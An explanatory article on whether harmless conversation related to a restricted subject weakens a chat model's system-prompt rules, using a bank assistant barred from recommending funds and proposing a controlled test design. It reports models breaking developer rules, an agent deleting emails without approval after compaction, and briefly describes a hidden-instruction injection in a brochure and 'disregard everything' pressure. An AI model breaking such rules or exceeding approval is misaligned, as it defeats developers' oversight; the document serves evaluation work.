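# How harmless, related context can weaken a language model's earlier restrictions

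## What an earlier restriction is, and what counts as related harmless context

A chat model is a language model trained to answer messages in a conversation. Companies that build products on chat models often want to limit what the model will do. An airline may not want its assistant to comment on the weather, and a bank may not want its assistant to pick investments for customers. Companies usually set such a limit with a restriction, a rule placed before the customer's first message that tells the model not to do or discuss something. The model has to follow the rule for the rest of the conversation, much of which may be ordinary talk about the subject the rule covers. Researchers have known for some years that models tend to follow an early instruction less well as a conversation grows, but they know much less about whether the subject of the conversation matters.

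### How a chat model receives its input

A person using a chatbot sees separate messages, but the model receives them as one long sequence. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role that marks its source: OpenAI itself (system), the company building the application (developer), the end user (user), the model's own earlier replies (assistant), or a program such as a web search (tool). A document has no role of its own and arrives inside a user message or a tool's output. Software joins all this in order and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context is all the text the model reads before it writes its next answer, and its length is measured in tokens. The system prompt is the part of the context that the developer places before the user's first message (OpenAI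 calls this a developer message, but it has the same function).

The model writes its answer one token at a time, adding each new token to the end of the sequence it uses to produce the next. A rule in the system prompt is part of that same sequence, perhaps thirty tokens near the start of a text that may run to many thousands. Training teaches the model to give those tokens more authority than a user's, but the model receives them as input in the same way as all the others.

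For each token it writes, a language model gives every token already in the context a weight, called attention, and tokens with larger weights contribute more to what comes next. Many components, called attention heads, do this in parallel, each with its own weights. Within a head the weights add up to one, so any weight given to later text leaves less for the system prompt. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, tracked one head of LLaMA2-7B, a small open model, through twelve conversations. The share of attention on the system prompt stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply but fell sharply from one turn to the next. They offer this as a hypothesis about why instructions fade, since they observed only that attention to the system prompt and adherence to its instructions decline together.

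### Rules in the context and trained refusals

In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith imagine an airline's system prompt with the line "Do not discuss current weather conditions even if asked to." They want Claude to follow it as a new employee would, assuming the airline has a sensible reason, such as not wanting to seem to forecast delays. The rule exists only in the context. General training doesn't forbid the topic, so without the rule the model would talk about the weather.

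A trained refusal, by contrast, is a model's learned tendency to decline harmful requests. It needs no instruction in the context because training has built it into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. ChatGPT's refusal to give instructions for self-harm is an example.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, had software summarise the conversation, which often removed the rule, and then asked for the forbidden action. When the rule was a company's own policy, such as a ban on emailing outsiders or a $100 spending limit, violations rose from 0% to 50%. When it matched a general safety norm, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, violations rose by only 6 percentage points, because the models often refused anyway.

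Context can still weaken trained refusals. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions. In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period, it may give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. The weights were the same throughout, and only the context had changed. But such a conversation is both long and close in subject to the refusal, so we can't tell from this example whether the length or the subject weakened the safeguards.

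Some of a model's behaviour is supposed to shift with context. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority, and contextual cues alone can override the lowest rank, guidelines. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the default against swearing. A developer's prohibition ranks above anything a user writes. OpenAI also wants lower-ranking text, including the model's own earlier replies, not to influence how the model interprets higher-ranking principles. By that standard, harmless conversation should not weaken a developer's rule. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models do not yet fully meet the specification, partly because no training process can cover every context that arises in use.

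### The bank's assistant

Suppose a bank's system prompt tells its assistant never to recommend a specific investment. One customer spends twenty turns on how fund fees work, why some funds cost more than others, and what it means for a fund to be risky. Another spends twenty turns on gardening. Then both ask which fund to buy. The assistant would break the rule by naming a fund, but not by explaining how to compare funds or suggesting an adviser. Refusing to explain what a management fee is would be over-refusal, because the bank never prohibited such explanations.

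The conversation about fees and risk is related context, meaning harmless text that is close in subject to what is restricted but neither asks for the restricted content nor contains it. The gardening text is unrelated context. If the customer asks at turn six which of two funds is better, the conversation is no longer harmless in this sense, because it now includes a request for what the rule forbids. The assistant's replies must also fit the definition. If it praises a particular fund at turn nine, the restriction has already failed, and the context at turn twenty-one includes that precedent.

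Relatedness is also a matter of degree (mortgages and household budgets are less related than funds but more related than roses), and it depends on what the rule covers. The bank forbids only one act within a subject, so plenty of discussion of that subject is still harmless. The airline forbids the whole subject, so harmless related context would have to be about nearby topics, such as airports or packing.

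The subject of the harmless context may matter because language models assign a higher probability to words when related words have come before. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) describes a 2020 experiment in which Misra and colleagues put words in front of sentences such as "I wanted to become a..." and looked at what BERT, an early language model, predicted next. "Pilot" became more probable after "airplane" than after a control word such as "table". By the same logic, twenty turns about funds should make the names of funds and the phrases of financial advice more probable. But BERT had no rule to follow in that experiment, so the result doesn't show whether this effect is ever strong enough to override an instruction against using such words.

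### Erosion, and four things that resemble it

Erosion means that harmless text around a restriction has made the model more likely to break it, even though the restriction remains in the context, unchanged and in force. The model may still be able to recite the rule. In *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?*, Han (2025) found that GPT models were good at repeating earlier instructions but weaker at keeping a secret when told to in an earlier turn. A model that fails to apply a rule can therefore appear to have forgotten it.

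Sometimes the earlier restriction is no longer in the model's input. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens, called its context window. When a conversation approaches that limit, software cuts old messages or replaces them with a summary, a step engineers call compaction. The model no longer receives whatever compaction discards (*Context Compaction Theory*, 2026). In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent (a model that acts through software tools) to suggest emails for deletion and to do nothing until told. The agent deleted emails without approval in none of 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of 100 afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the instruction.

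Prohibitions seem especially likely to be lost when earlier context is summarized. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied programming tasks that opened with three rules against cheating. The first summary lost about one of the three on average. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone around six times more often than descriptions of what to build.

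Chen's comparison separates the effect of deleting a rule from the effect of context length. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when it was visible in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens. When a summary left the rule out, the model broke it 60% of the time, and when Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the rate returned to zero. This is convincing evidence that deletion matters, but weaker evidence that length is harmless, since 5,900 tokens is a short context by current standards. Restoring a rule also does not always prevent violations. When Wang and colleagues restated theirs straight after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In the session they illustrate, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out, which may be part of the reason.

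The bank should check where the rule is stored. In a test on three models, Chen found no rise in violations after compaction when the rule was in a system message that the software preserved. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was a standing instruction from the user, 45 when it was an entry in the agent's memory, and 33 when it arrived in a tool's output.

**Injection.** The customer might upload a fund's brochure in which someone has hidden a line telling any AI system to recommend that fund. If the assistant obeys, it does so because of the instruction, not the brochure's subject. OpenAI gives quoted text and tool output no authority by default, and Askell and Carlsmith ask that Claude treat instructions inside documents as information about the document. A brochure without such a line can still be related context.

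A customer can also put **pressure** on the rule openly, by ordering the assistant to ignore its instructions or by asking repeatedly. In one of OpenAI's examples, a student tells a maths tutor to disregard everything and solve the problem, and the tutor should keep giving hints. Pressure that builds slowly can look like erosion. *Drift No More?* (2025) includes a test in which a model must keep to fixed constraints, such as a word limit, while later turns add conflicting stylistic instructions. In the example conversation, LLaMA-3.1-8B exceeded the limit on the second and third turns and recovered after a reminder on the fourth, while GPT-4.1 complied throughout. Unlike talk about fund fees, the later turns in this test worked against the rule.

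Rules also change for good reasons. Wang and colleagues define a standing constraint as one that holds until someone revises or revokes it, or until its scope ends. If the bank adds a developer message halfway through that permits recommendations from an approved list, the model should name a fund on that list rather than follow the old rule. Han includes a task that tests for this kind of updating.

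Under OpenAI's scheme, a later instruction replaces an earlier one of the same rank. If the customer had said at the start "don't recommend me anything today" and later asked which fund to buy, the request could reasonably count as a change of mind, and answering it would not clearly be a violation. The bank's rule avoids that ambiguity because the bank wrote it as the developer, and customers, who rank below the developer, cannot lift it unless the bank lets them.

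### The exact question

With those cases set aside, the question is narrow. Keep the length of the context, the position of the restriction and the wording of the final request the same, and change only the subject of the harmless text. The violation rate is the share of test answers that break the restriction. What matters is the difference

$$D = V_{\text{related}} - V_{\text{unrelated}}$$

between the violation rate after related context and the rate after unrelated context. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bank's assistant names a fund in 12 of 100 conversations about fees and in 4 of 100 about gardening. Then $D$ is 8 percentage points, and closeness of subject has weakened the rule. If it names a fund in 12 of 100 either way, $D$ is zero, however much worse that is than the assistant's record in a fresh conversation.

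Most research on fading instructions has studied the length of the conversation rather than how closely it relates to the instructions. Li and colleagues had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts, and found that LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5, both old models now, drifted from their instructions within eight rounds. They chose the prompts and opening lines at random, so they did not test whether the closeness of the conversation to the instructions mattered. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites later studies in which compliance falls across several kinds of model as the conversation gets longer, and *DIAL* (2026) attributes the drift to attention that decays with length. These accounts of length are compatible with any value of $D$.

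The effect could also be negative, with related text making a model more careful by keeping the subject of the rule, and perhaps the rule itself, prominent in the context. OpenAI, in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), reported training its models to let earlier signs of danger change how they handle a later request that looks ordinary. In the company's internal tests on long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. The earlier messages contained warning signs, so they were not harmless context, and the result does not carry over directly to a customer asking about fees. It does show that earlier text on a sensitive subject can make a model more cautious, and that training can strengthen this effect. The direction of the effect may well differ between models, or between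 a bank's rule and a trained refusal. If so, an average near zero could hide increases in some cases and decreases in others.

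## How to test whether subject matter, and not length, weakens a restriction

To find $D$ for its own assistant, the bank has to run the same test several times, changing only the text between the rule and the final request. It writes a rule whose violation it can recognise and measures how often the assistant breaks that rule with no text in between. It then measures again with harmless texts of equal length on different subjects, and repeats the comparison at several lengths. The main difficulty is keeping everything else the same when the subject changes.

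### Choosing the rule and the request

*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) tests only rules that stay in force across turns, are separate from the immediate task, and leave the model an acceptable answer at every turn. The bank's rule qualifies because the assistant can always answer without recommending a fund.

Rules about form are the easiest to score. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, used rules such as a ban on bullet points, so that a program could find violations by searching the text. But a ban on bullet points has no subject matter, so a conversation can't be related to it the way talk about fees is related to the bank's rule. The bank needs a rule about content that is nearly as easy to score. It could list ten funds in the system prompt and count an answer as a violation if it recommends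 one of them. A program can search the answers for the ten names, and a person can then decide whether the assistant recommended the fund or only mentioned it. The list also gives the assistant the same names to choose from in every condition.

A multiple-choice request would make that decision unnecessary. *MWE-ECL* (2026), which tests whether models use distant text to interpret an idiom, has fixed answer options for this reason. The drawback is that the bank's customers rarely ask for advice in that form.

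The wording of the rule has to stay the same in every condition, because changing it could produce a larger difference than the one the bank is looking for. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026), which tested instructions involving exact counts, one phrasing with "avoid" lowered compliance by 20.5 percentage points compared with an equivalent positive phrasing. But in Zhu and Yuan's tests, rewording the rules changed compliance by only a few points.

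The next step is to measure the violation rate with no added text. If it is already close to 100%, added text cannot raise it much. GPT-4o-mini, for example, broke at least one of Gamage's rules in every trial, with or without added text. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) dealt with a related problem by screening their harmful requests and keeping 50 that models refused when no other text came before them. A tester who screens requests this way should measure the violation rate without added text again in a fresh run, because some requests will have passed the screening by chance.

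### The four conditions

| Text between rule and request | The bank's version | What a higher violation rate than in the row above suggests |
|---|---|---|
| None | The request follows the rule at once | (starting rate) |
| Meaningless | Scrambled words laid out as twenty turns | Length alone weakens the rule |
| Unrelated | Twenty turns about gardening | Coherent conversation weakens it, whatever the subject |
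| Related | Twenty turns about fund fees | Closeness of subject weakens it |

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, used all three kinds of added text, plus a fourth made up of other tasks.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bank's assistant recommends a fund in 10% of trials with no added text, 16% after the gardening conversation and 30% after the conversation about fees. Related text has raised the rate by 20 points. Unrelated text of the same length raised it by 6, so those 6 points don't depend on the subject. The other 14 are $D$, and dividing them by the whole increase gives the share due to meaning:

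$$\frac{V_{\text{related}} - V_{\text{unrelated}}}{V_{\text{related}} - V_{\text{none}}} = \frac{30 - 16}{30 - 10} = 70\%$$

This share is informative only when related text raises the rate by a clear margin. If the three rates were 10%, 9% and 11%, the formula would give 200%, even though the differences are probably noise. The bank should therefore report the three rates as well as the share.

Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, made a similar comparison for a different problem. They gave small models a question and a passage containing the answer, then added 19 passages that did not contain it. Phi-2 gave exactly the right answer 52.5% of the time with the correct passage alone, but 24.5% of the time when the 19 added passages closely matched the question. Replacing 15 of the 19 with less relevant passages from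 the same collection raised accuracy to 30.5%. By the formula above, competition from closely matching passages accounts for 6 of the 28 percentage points lost, or about 21%. The true share may well be larger, since four closely matching passages remained in the control.

This result supports the method but is weak evidence about restrictions, because choosing the wrong passage is different from breaking a rule. It also shows that the outcome depends a lot on how the tester builds the texts. For a second model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the recovery was 4.5 points with 50-word passages, which could have been chance, and zero with 80-word passages.

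### Matching everything except the subject

The unrelated text has to match the related text in form as well as length. Suppose the bank compared twenty turns of chat about fees with a gardening manual pasted in as one block. Only the chat would contain replies from the assistant, twenty of them, so either the subject or the replies could explain a difference in violations.

Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the form of the preceding text matters. For most models, attack success first peaked after 512 to 1,024 tokens of questions and answers, but after 4,096 to 16,384 tokens of continuous prose. The questions and answers were harmful and the prose was not, so form wasn't the only difference. But in the team's other tests, harmless questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones, which makes form the likelier explanation.

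Scrambled words are a poor substitute for real prose because they differ from the related text in fluency as well as subject. Repantis and colleagues used real passages in both conditions to avoid this problem. The meaningless condition is still useful, but the bank shouldn't calculate $D$ from it.

Equal length means an equal number of tokens, counted with the tested model's tokenizer. Gamage's neutral items averaged 620 tokens, which made them 29% longer than the related items, at 482. If longer text weakens rules more, longer neutral items hide part of the effect of subject matter, and longer related items could create an apparent effect where there is none.

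Unrelated text may affect a model's behavior even when it is well matched. In *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026), researchers replaced an agent's notes with irrelevant, made-up notes of the same format, position and length. The agent looked up more information in all 20 runs, and did so more often than when it had no notes. In the bank's test, a question about funds continues a conversation about fees but interrupts one about gardening, and the interruption might change the answer. The bank can begin the final request with the same words in every condition, such as "I have a separate question", and check that several unrelated subjects give similar rates.

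The rule also has to stay at the start of the prompt and the request at the end. Hadeliya and colleagues found that the same padding hurt two agents' performance more when it came after the task description than before it. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) describes how to isolate the effect of position by moving identical padding from the front of the prompt to the back, which keeps the length constant.

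Testers then need to repeat the comparison at several lengths, because $D$ may grow, shrink or change sign as the conversation gets longer. *MWE-ECL* covers seven lengths, from no filler to about 131,000 tokens. Adding filler both lengthens the context and moves the rule further from the request, and the main *MWE-ECL* tests do not separate these two changes. This does not distort $D$, since both conditions change equally. To find out why longer contexts have higher violation rates, a tester could put some of the filler before the rule, which adds length without adding distance.

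### Grading closeness of subject

The bank can use an embedding model to measure how close each conversation is to the bank's rule. The model turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Testers usually compare two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

The same cosine can indicate different degrees of similarity in different embedding models. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) compares six models with human ratings of similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. Among pairs of texts with a cosine near 0.8, the average human rating was between 0.70 and 0.76 for three of the models, but only about 0.2 for two others. Still, all six ranked the pairs about equally well. The bank can therefore use an embedding model to rank its conversations by closeness to the rule, but it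 should check a cutoff of 0.8 against human ratings before treating everything above it as related.

A study could also ask several people, without telling them the purpose of the test, to rate how close each conversation is to choosing an investment. Using texts with several degrees of closeness makes the evidence stronger. If violations rise steadily from gardening to household budgets to mortgages to fund fees, closeness is a better explanation than something unusual about the gardening text.

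The related text must not contain the answer. Repantis and colleagues removed every added passage that included the correct answer's wording. The bank can search for its ten fund names, then read the conversations for recommendations that don't use those names, such as "the cheap tracker is the obvious pick".

Related text can also repeat the rule's wording and so reinforce the rule. To avoid this, Zhu and Yuan kept the word overlap between the rule and each later turn below 0.05. They calculated overlap by leaving out common function words, then dividing the number of distinct words the two share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. A text with low overlap can still be related to the rule. For example, "which charges eat into my returns?" shares no words with "never recommend a specific investment", but both are about investing.

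### Fixed, rule-abiding histories

If the assistant writes its own replies during the test, it may recommend a fund partway through the conversation about fees, but it has little occasion to do so in a conversation about gardening. $D$ then combines the effect of subject matter with the effect of the assistant imitating its own earlier violations.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated the effect of imitating earlier mistakes from the effect of length. They had models keep a running sum over many turns, and replaced the models' earlier answers with histories in which a chosen share was wrong. With a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which they attributed to length. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. The largest models they tested lost almost no accuracy to length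 but still made more mistakes after a history of mistakes. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not make more mistakes after such a history. Refusals can persist in a similar way. In *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026), LLaMA-3.1 tended to repeat its earlier behaviour even when the researchers held the question fixed.

The remedy is to write the conversations in advance, including the assistant's replies, and to check that every reply obeys the rule, so that each trial starts from the same text. Gamage scored models on conversations the models had written themselves, and left it to later work to test histories in which every reply obeys the rule.

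Fixed replies can themselves change how the model behaves. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), correct fixed histories stopped a model's performance from collapsing under one overloaded prompt. But those histories contained real wind and pressure readings, and the model began adding such readings unprompted, with invented values. In the bank example, a similar problem would arise if the assistant declined to recommend a fund in a fixed reply. That reply would be an example of following the rule, and it would appear only in the related conversation, so it would lower $D$. The best histories therefore give the assistant no occasion to apply the rule.

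Replacement replies should also be as long as the originals. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) compares conversations with and without the model's own earlier wording, and includes a length-matched version to show that shortening the conversations did not explain the effect.

A tester who cleans an agent's transcript should also reset the files, mailboxes and other systems. If the agent has already sent a forbidden email, editing the transcript doesn't remove the email, and *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) warns against correcting one without the other.

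The bank could also run the test with replies the assistant writes itself, since that is closer to what customers will experience. If $D$ is much larger in this version, a likely reason is that the assistant is imitating its earlier violations.

### What to record

The main measure is the violation rate, but an assistant that produces confused text or refuses every request will also have a low rate, because it never recommends a fund. Hadeliya and colleagues therefore gave their agents harmless tasks as well as harmful ones, which shows whether long contexts have damaged the agents' general ability. In a small check by Zhu and Yuan, DeepSeek-v4-Flash obeyed the rule in all ten answers but completed the customer's immediate task in only five. The bank should include permitted questions, such as what a management fee is, and count refusals to answer them separately as over-refusals.

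For trained refusals, the tester also has to separate fulfilling a harmful request from merely not refusing it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses a five-point scale: outright refusal, evasion, partial compliance, compliance with reservations, and full compliance. The researchers count an answer as harmful from partial compliance upward. This excludes evasive answers, which don't refuse outright but don't give the user what they asked for either.

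A recall probe tests whether the model can still state the rule. Asking in the main conversation would remind the model of the rule just before the test, so Zhu and Yuan copy the conversation and ask in the copy. A failed probe doesn't always mean the model has lost the rule. In one of their examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined to state a rule that it was following.

The test should also record answer length, because a longer answer has more room for a violation. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) describes two checks: comparing only pairs of answers whose lengths differ by no more than about 20%, and adjusting for length statistically. For Qwen models, an apparent rise in made-up claims disappeared after adjustment, but a decline in following instructions remained. If talk about fees makes the bank's assistant write longer answers, and it recommends funds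 more often in longer answers, the related context has still caused those violations, so the adjusted figure helps explain $D$ but should not replace it.

### Errors by automated judges

Testers with hundreds of answers to score often use a second language model as a judge. This can work well when the rules are clear. Zhu and Yuan's judge agreed with the majority of human raters on 93.3% of 120 answers, and Kim and colleagues found that the judge they chose was more than 96% accurate.

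Judges can do much worse on harder cases. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected 6,642 human labels and found that four safety judges did only slightly better than chance on average. One of them, the HarmBench classifier, correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's. These figures are low partly because people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. That left out the obvious refusals, which are easy to classify, so accuracy on a full set of answers would be higher. But wrongly flagging answers as harmful still inflates attack success rates, and in one comparison the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest after correction. Using several judges didn't reliably fix this, because on some requests nearly all of them agreed and were wrong.

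If the errors are known, a tester can correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a sample of answers and using it to estimate the judge's sensitivity (the share of real violations it catches) and specificity (the share of innocent answers it clears). The standard correction is

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{judged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

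Suppose the bank's judge catches 90% of violations and clears 95% of answers that contain none. True violation rates of 16% and 30% would appear as 18.6% and 30.5%, and the 14-point gap would shrink to about 12. The formula recovers the true rates.

A judge whose error rates differ between conditions is a bigger problem. After a conversation about fees, even answers that don't break the restriction may use many fund terms, and the judge might wrongly flag 15% of them instead of 5%. If the true violation rate were 16% in both conditions, the judge would report 18.6% after gardening and 27% after fees. Correcting both with the error rates from the gardening answers would widen this false gap from 8.4 to about 10 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against using one calibration for everything being compared without a justification. The bank needs a hand-labelled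 sample from each condition, and the people labelling it should not know which condition an answer came from.

### How many trials

The invented gap of 14 points looks large, but a small test could produce it by chance. With $n$ independent trials in each condition, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{n} + \frac{0.16 \times 0.84}{n}}$$

With 30 trials per condition, the number Gamage ran for most combinations of model, condition and depth, the standard error of the gap is about 11 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to 35 points, so it includes zero. With 300 trials per condition, the standard error is about 3.4 points and the interval runs from about 7 to 21. The share due to meaning is less certain than the gap because it also depends on the starting rate. Even with 300 trials per condition, an estimated share of 70% has an interval of roughly 45% to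 95%.

These figures assume that every trial is independent. Ten answers to the same conversation aren't independent, because whatever makes the model likely to break the restriction in that conversation affects all ten. If the bank draws ten answers from each of 30 conversations, and answers within a conversation have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error rises from 3.4 to about 6.5 points. Miller, in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), gives formulas that allow for such clusters. *evalci* (2026), a software library that implements them, cites cases where the correct standard error is more than three times the one that assumes independence. Adding conversations therefore reduces the standard error more than adding answers to the same ones.

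The bank can recover some of the lost precision by pairing, which means using the same final requests in every condition and calculating the difference between conditions for each request before averaging. Some requests are more likely than others to make the model break the restriction, and pairing cancels out those differences.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds a simple check, which compares two samples from the same model where no true difference exists. The bank can do this by running the gardening condition twice and treating the second run as if it were the related condition. Most such comparisons should give a gap close to zero. If gaps of 10 points are common, the bank has underestimated its noise, and a 14-point gap between gardening and fees is weak evidence that the subject matters.

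## What happens to developers' instructions during long, related tasks

Harmless text can be related to the subject a rule restricts or to the task the model is working on. Suppose the bank's assistant is helping a customer open a savings account. Text about application forms is related to that task but has little to do with recommending investments, which the rule restricts. $D$ measures the effect of text related to the restricted subject, such as a discussion of fund fees. Most studies of developers' instructions have used text related to the task, because an agent in the middle of a long job mostly collects text about that job.

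### Eight formatting rules in a debugging session

Gamage's experiment comes closest to the test the bank needs. Its three conditions differ only in the text added to the context. In 4,416 trials, 12 models from eight providers investigated why a web application had lost its connection to a cache. On the second turn, the user told the model to read a policy file and acknowledge its eight rules. The user asked for specific logs on a few turns and told the model to carry on investigating on the rest. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asked for a detailed summary of the incident, and a program checked the summary against the rules.

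Three of the rules were requirements: start every reply with a status label, end it with an audit mark, and include the incident number. The other five were prohibitions on bullet points, headers, code blocks, the first person and the word "however". Gamage treats them as stand-ins for security instructions in a system prompt. But the rules were in a file that the user told the model to read, which presumably gave them a user's authority at most, not a developer's, so models might follow a real system prompt better.

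In the first condition, the model had only three basic tools, for reading files, running commands and searching logs. The second added descriptions of 20 tools for cloud operations, such as setting up a database or replacing access keys, which took up about 10,000 tokens. The third was a control of matching length, with descriptions of 20 monitoring tools in place of the cloud tools. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B were tested in the third condition.

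In the best-known result, Mistral Large 3 with no added descriptions avoided bullet points in 73% of answers at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, yet it included the incident number every time. Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay during a long session while requirements persist. If so, a company that monitors an agent by checking for required outputs could miss that the agent is breaking its prohibitions.

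Gamage's full results, which report compliance with each rule for four models, show a less clear split between prohibitions and requirements. The ban on bullet points was the only prohibition that more than one model broke often. Mistral also used more code blocks as the session went on, but all four models obeyed the other three prohibitions in at least 87% of answers at every depth. Qwen 3.5 left out the required audit mark in more than half of its answers at every depth. The evidence is therefore mainly about the ban on bullet points, which models tend to use in answers like detailed incident summaries.

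Gemma 4 31B broke the rule against bullet points in only two of 363 trials and broke no other rule. A long debugging session therefore doesn't always weaken the bullet-point rule, even though it weakened in the other models. Gamage suggests that Gemma's training or the way its server handles instructions may explain the difference, but did not test either explanation.

### How much the meaning of the added text explains

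Gamage estimates that the meaning of the cloud-tool descriptions, rather than their length, accounts for 62% to 100% of the extra failures they caused in two models. Averaged over the six depths, these descriptions raised the share of Gemini trials with at least one broken rule by 12.7 percentage points. The monitoring descriptions raised it by about 5 points, which leaves about 8 points, or 62% of the increase, due to meaning. In Llama, the cloud-tool descriptions added 7.3 points and the monitoring descriptions added nothing, so the share due to meaning is 100%.

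This can't explain Mistral's fall from 73% to 33%, which happened without any added descriptions, in a model that was never tested with the length-matched control. The text added between turn 5 and turn 16 was the debugging session itself, including any bullet points Mistral had already used.

The cloud-tool descriptions did make a large difference early in the session. By turn 25 the difference had mostly gone in Mistral and Qwen, though not in Nemotron:

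| Model | Answers without bullet points, no added descriptions (turn 5 → turn 25) | The same, with cloud-tool descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73% → 20% | 50% → 20% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60% → 10% | 10% → 7% |
| Nemotron 120B | 77% → 63% | 43% → 40% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% |

The results are similar across all 12 models. On average, the cloud-tool descriptions raised the share of trials with a broken rule by about 13 percentage points at turn 5 and by less than 1 point at turn 20. The difference rose again to about 6 points at turn 25, mostly because of Nemotron and GPT-4.1. For Gemini, one of the two models behind the estimate, the increase grew from 22 points at turn 5 to 34 at turn 13, but by turn 25 the model broke a rule 10 points less often with the descriptions than without them. Some of the shrinkage must be a floor effect, since Qwen's compliance was already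 near zero. That doesn't explain Gemini or Llama, which still kept every rule in about half of their trials at turn 25. Perhaps the same 10,000 tokens have less effect when the context is already long.

The estimate also rests on few trials, about 180 per condition for each model. The 95% confidence interval is roughly −2 to 18 points for Gemini's 8-point difference and −1 to 16 for Llama's 7-point difference. Pooling the two models gives an interval of about 1 to 14, which just excludes zero. But every trial followed the same debugging script, so even the pooled interval is probably too narrow for a claim about debugging sessions in general.

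Two flaws in the control could instead have made the estimated share due to meaning too low. The monitoring descriptions were longer than the cloud-tool ones, and they were still technical text about computer infrastructure. The control could therefore have caused some of the damage it was meant to exclude.

Gamage also reports that the number of tokens in the context, but not the number of turns, predicts failure. This is weak evidence about the effect of length, because the trials with the most tokens tended to be those with the added descriptions. At turn 5, contexts averaged 12,623 tokens with the cloud-tool descriptions and 2,639 without. The descriptions may not even have pushed the rules further from the final request, because chat software usually puts tool descriptions at the start of the context, which here would be before the policy file.

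For the two models with a control, Gamage recorded only whether the model broke any of the eight rules, so we don't know whether the extra failures were bullet points or missing incident numbers.

Even if the effect of meaning is real, it is an effect of closeness to the task. Tools for managing cloud systems are closely related to debugging a web application but unrelated to bullet points. The tool descriptions may have given the model more to write about, making its summaries longer and more list-like, but this is a guess because Gamage did not adjust for answer length. That explanation would not apply to the bank, whose rule is about what the assistant says rather than how it formats its answers.

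### Conversations that stay on the subject

Zhu and Yuan built StateTrack-Bench from ordinary conversations in which the user sets one lasting rule and then asks several follow-up questions from the same field, such as cooking or travel. A final request tests whether the model still follows the rule. The rules include numerical limits, formats, personas, facts to remember and conditional instructions. Seven models each gave 125 test answers, spread evenly over turns 3, 5, 7, 10 and 12. An answer counted as a success only if it obeyed the rule and did what the user had just asked.

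Success rates ranged from 62.4% for Gemini-3.1-Pro to 100% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, with the other five models above 90%. The average was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Gemini's rate fell by 10 points between those turns. The other models' rates changed by at most 4 points, which is one answer out of 25, and three of them rose. If related conversation steadily weakened rules, nine more turns should have had a clearer effect.

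Models may follow instructions less reliably in longer conversations. In a pilot with 40 scenarios, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 96% at turn 12 to 82.5% at turn 50, and Gemini's fell from 54% to 32.5%. But in a separate check on numerical, format and conditional rules, GPT-5.4 obeyed 91.7% of the time at both depths, and the average across the six models tested fell only from 94.4% to 90.3%.

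None of these results gives a value for $D$, because StateTrack-Bench has no unrelated condition. Zhu and Yuan left out unrelated turns on purpose, arguing that such conversations would not resemble real use. That is a fair choice for a test of reliability, but it means the results don't show whether Gemini would have done better after ten turns on an unrelated topic. Some of the follow-up questions also put mild pressure on the model to break the rule, so these conversations are not purely harmless related context. For example, after a rule that every answer must have exactly three bullet points, the user asks for the pros and cons of each approach, which invites a longer answer.

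### Whether the models still knew the rule

In the most quoted result from StateTrack-Bench, models could still state the rule in 70 of 79 failures (88.6%). Gemini produced 47 of those failures. Without it, the figure is 27 of 32 (84.4%). Zhu and Yuan conclude that when models fail, they usually remember the rule but don't apply it.

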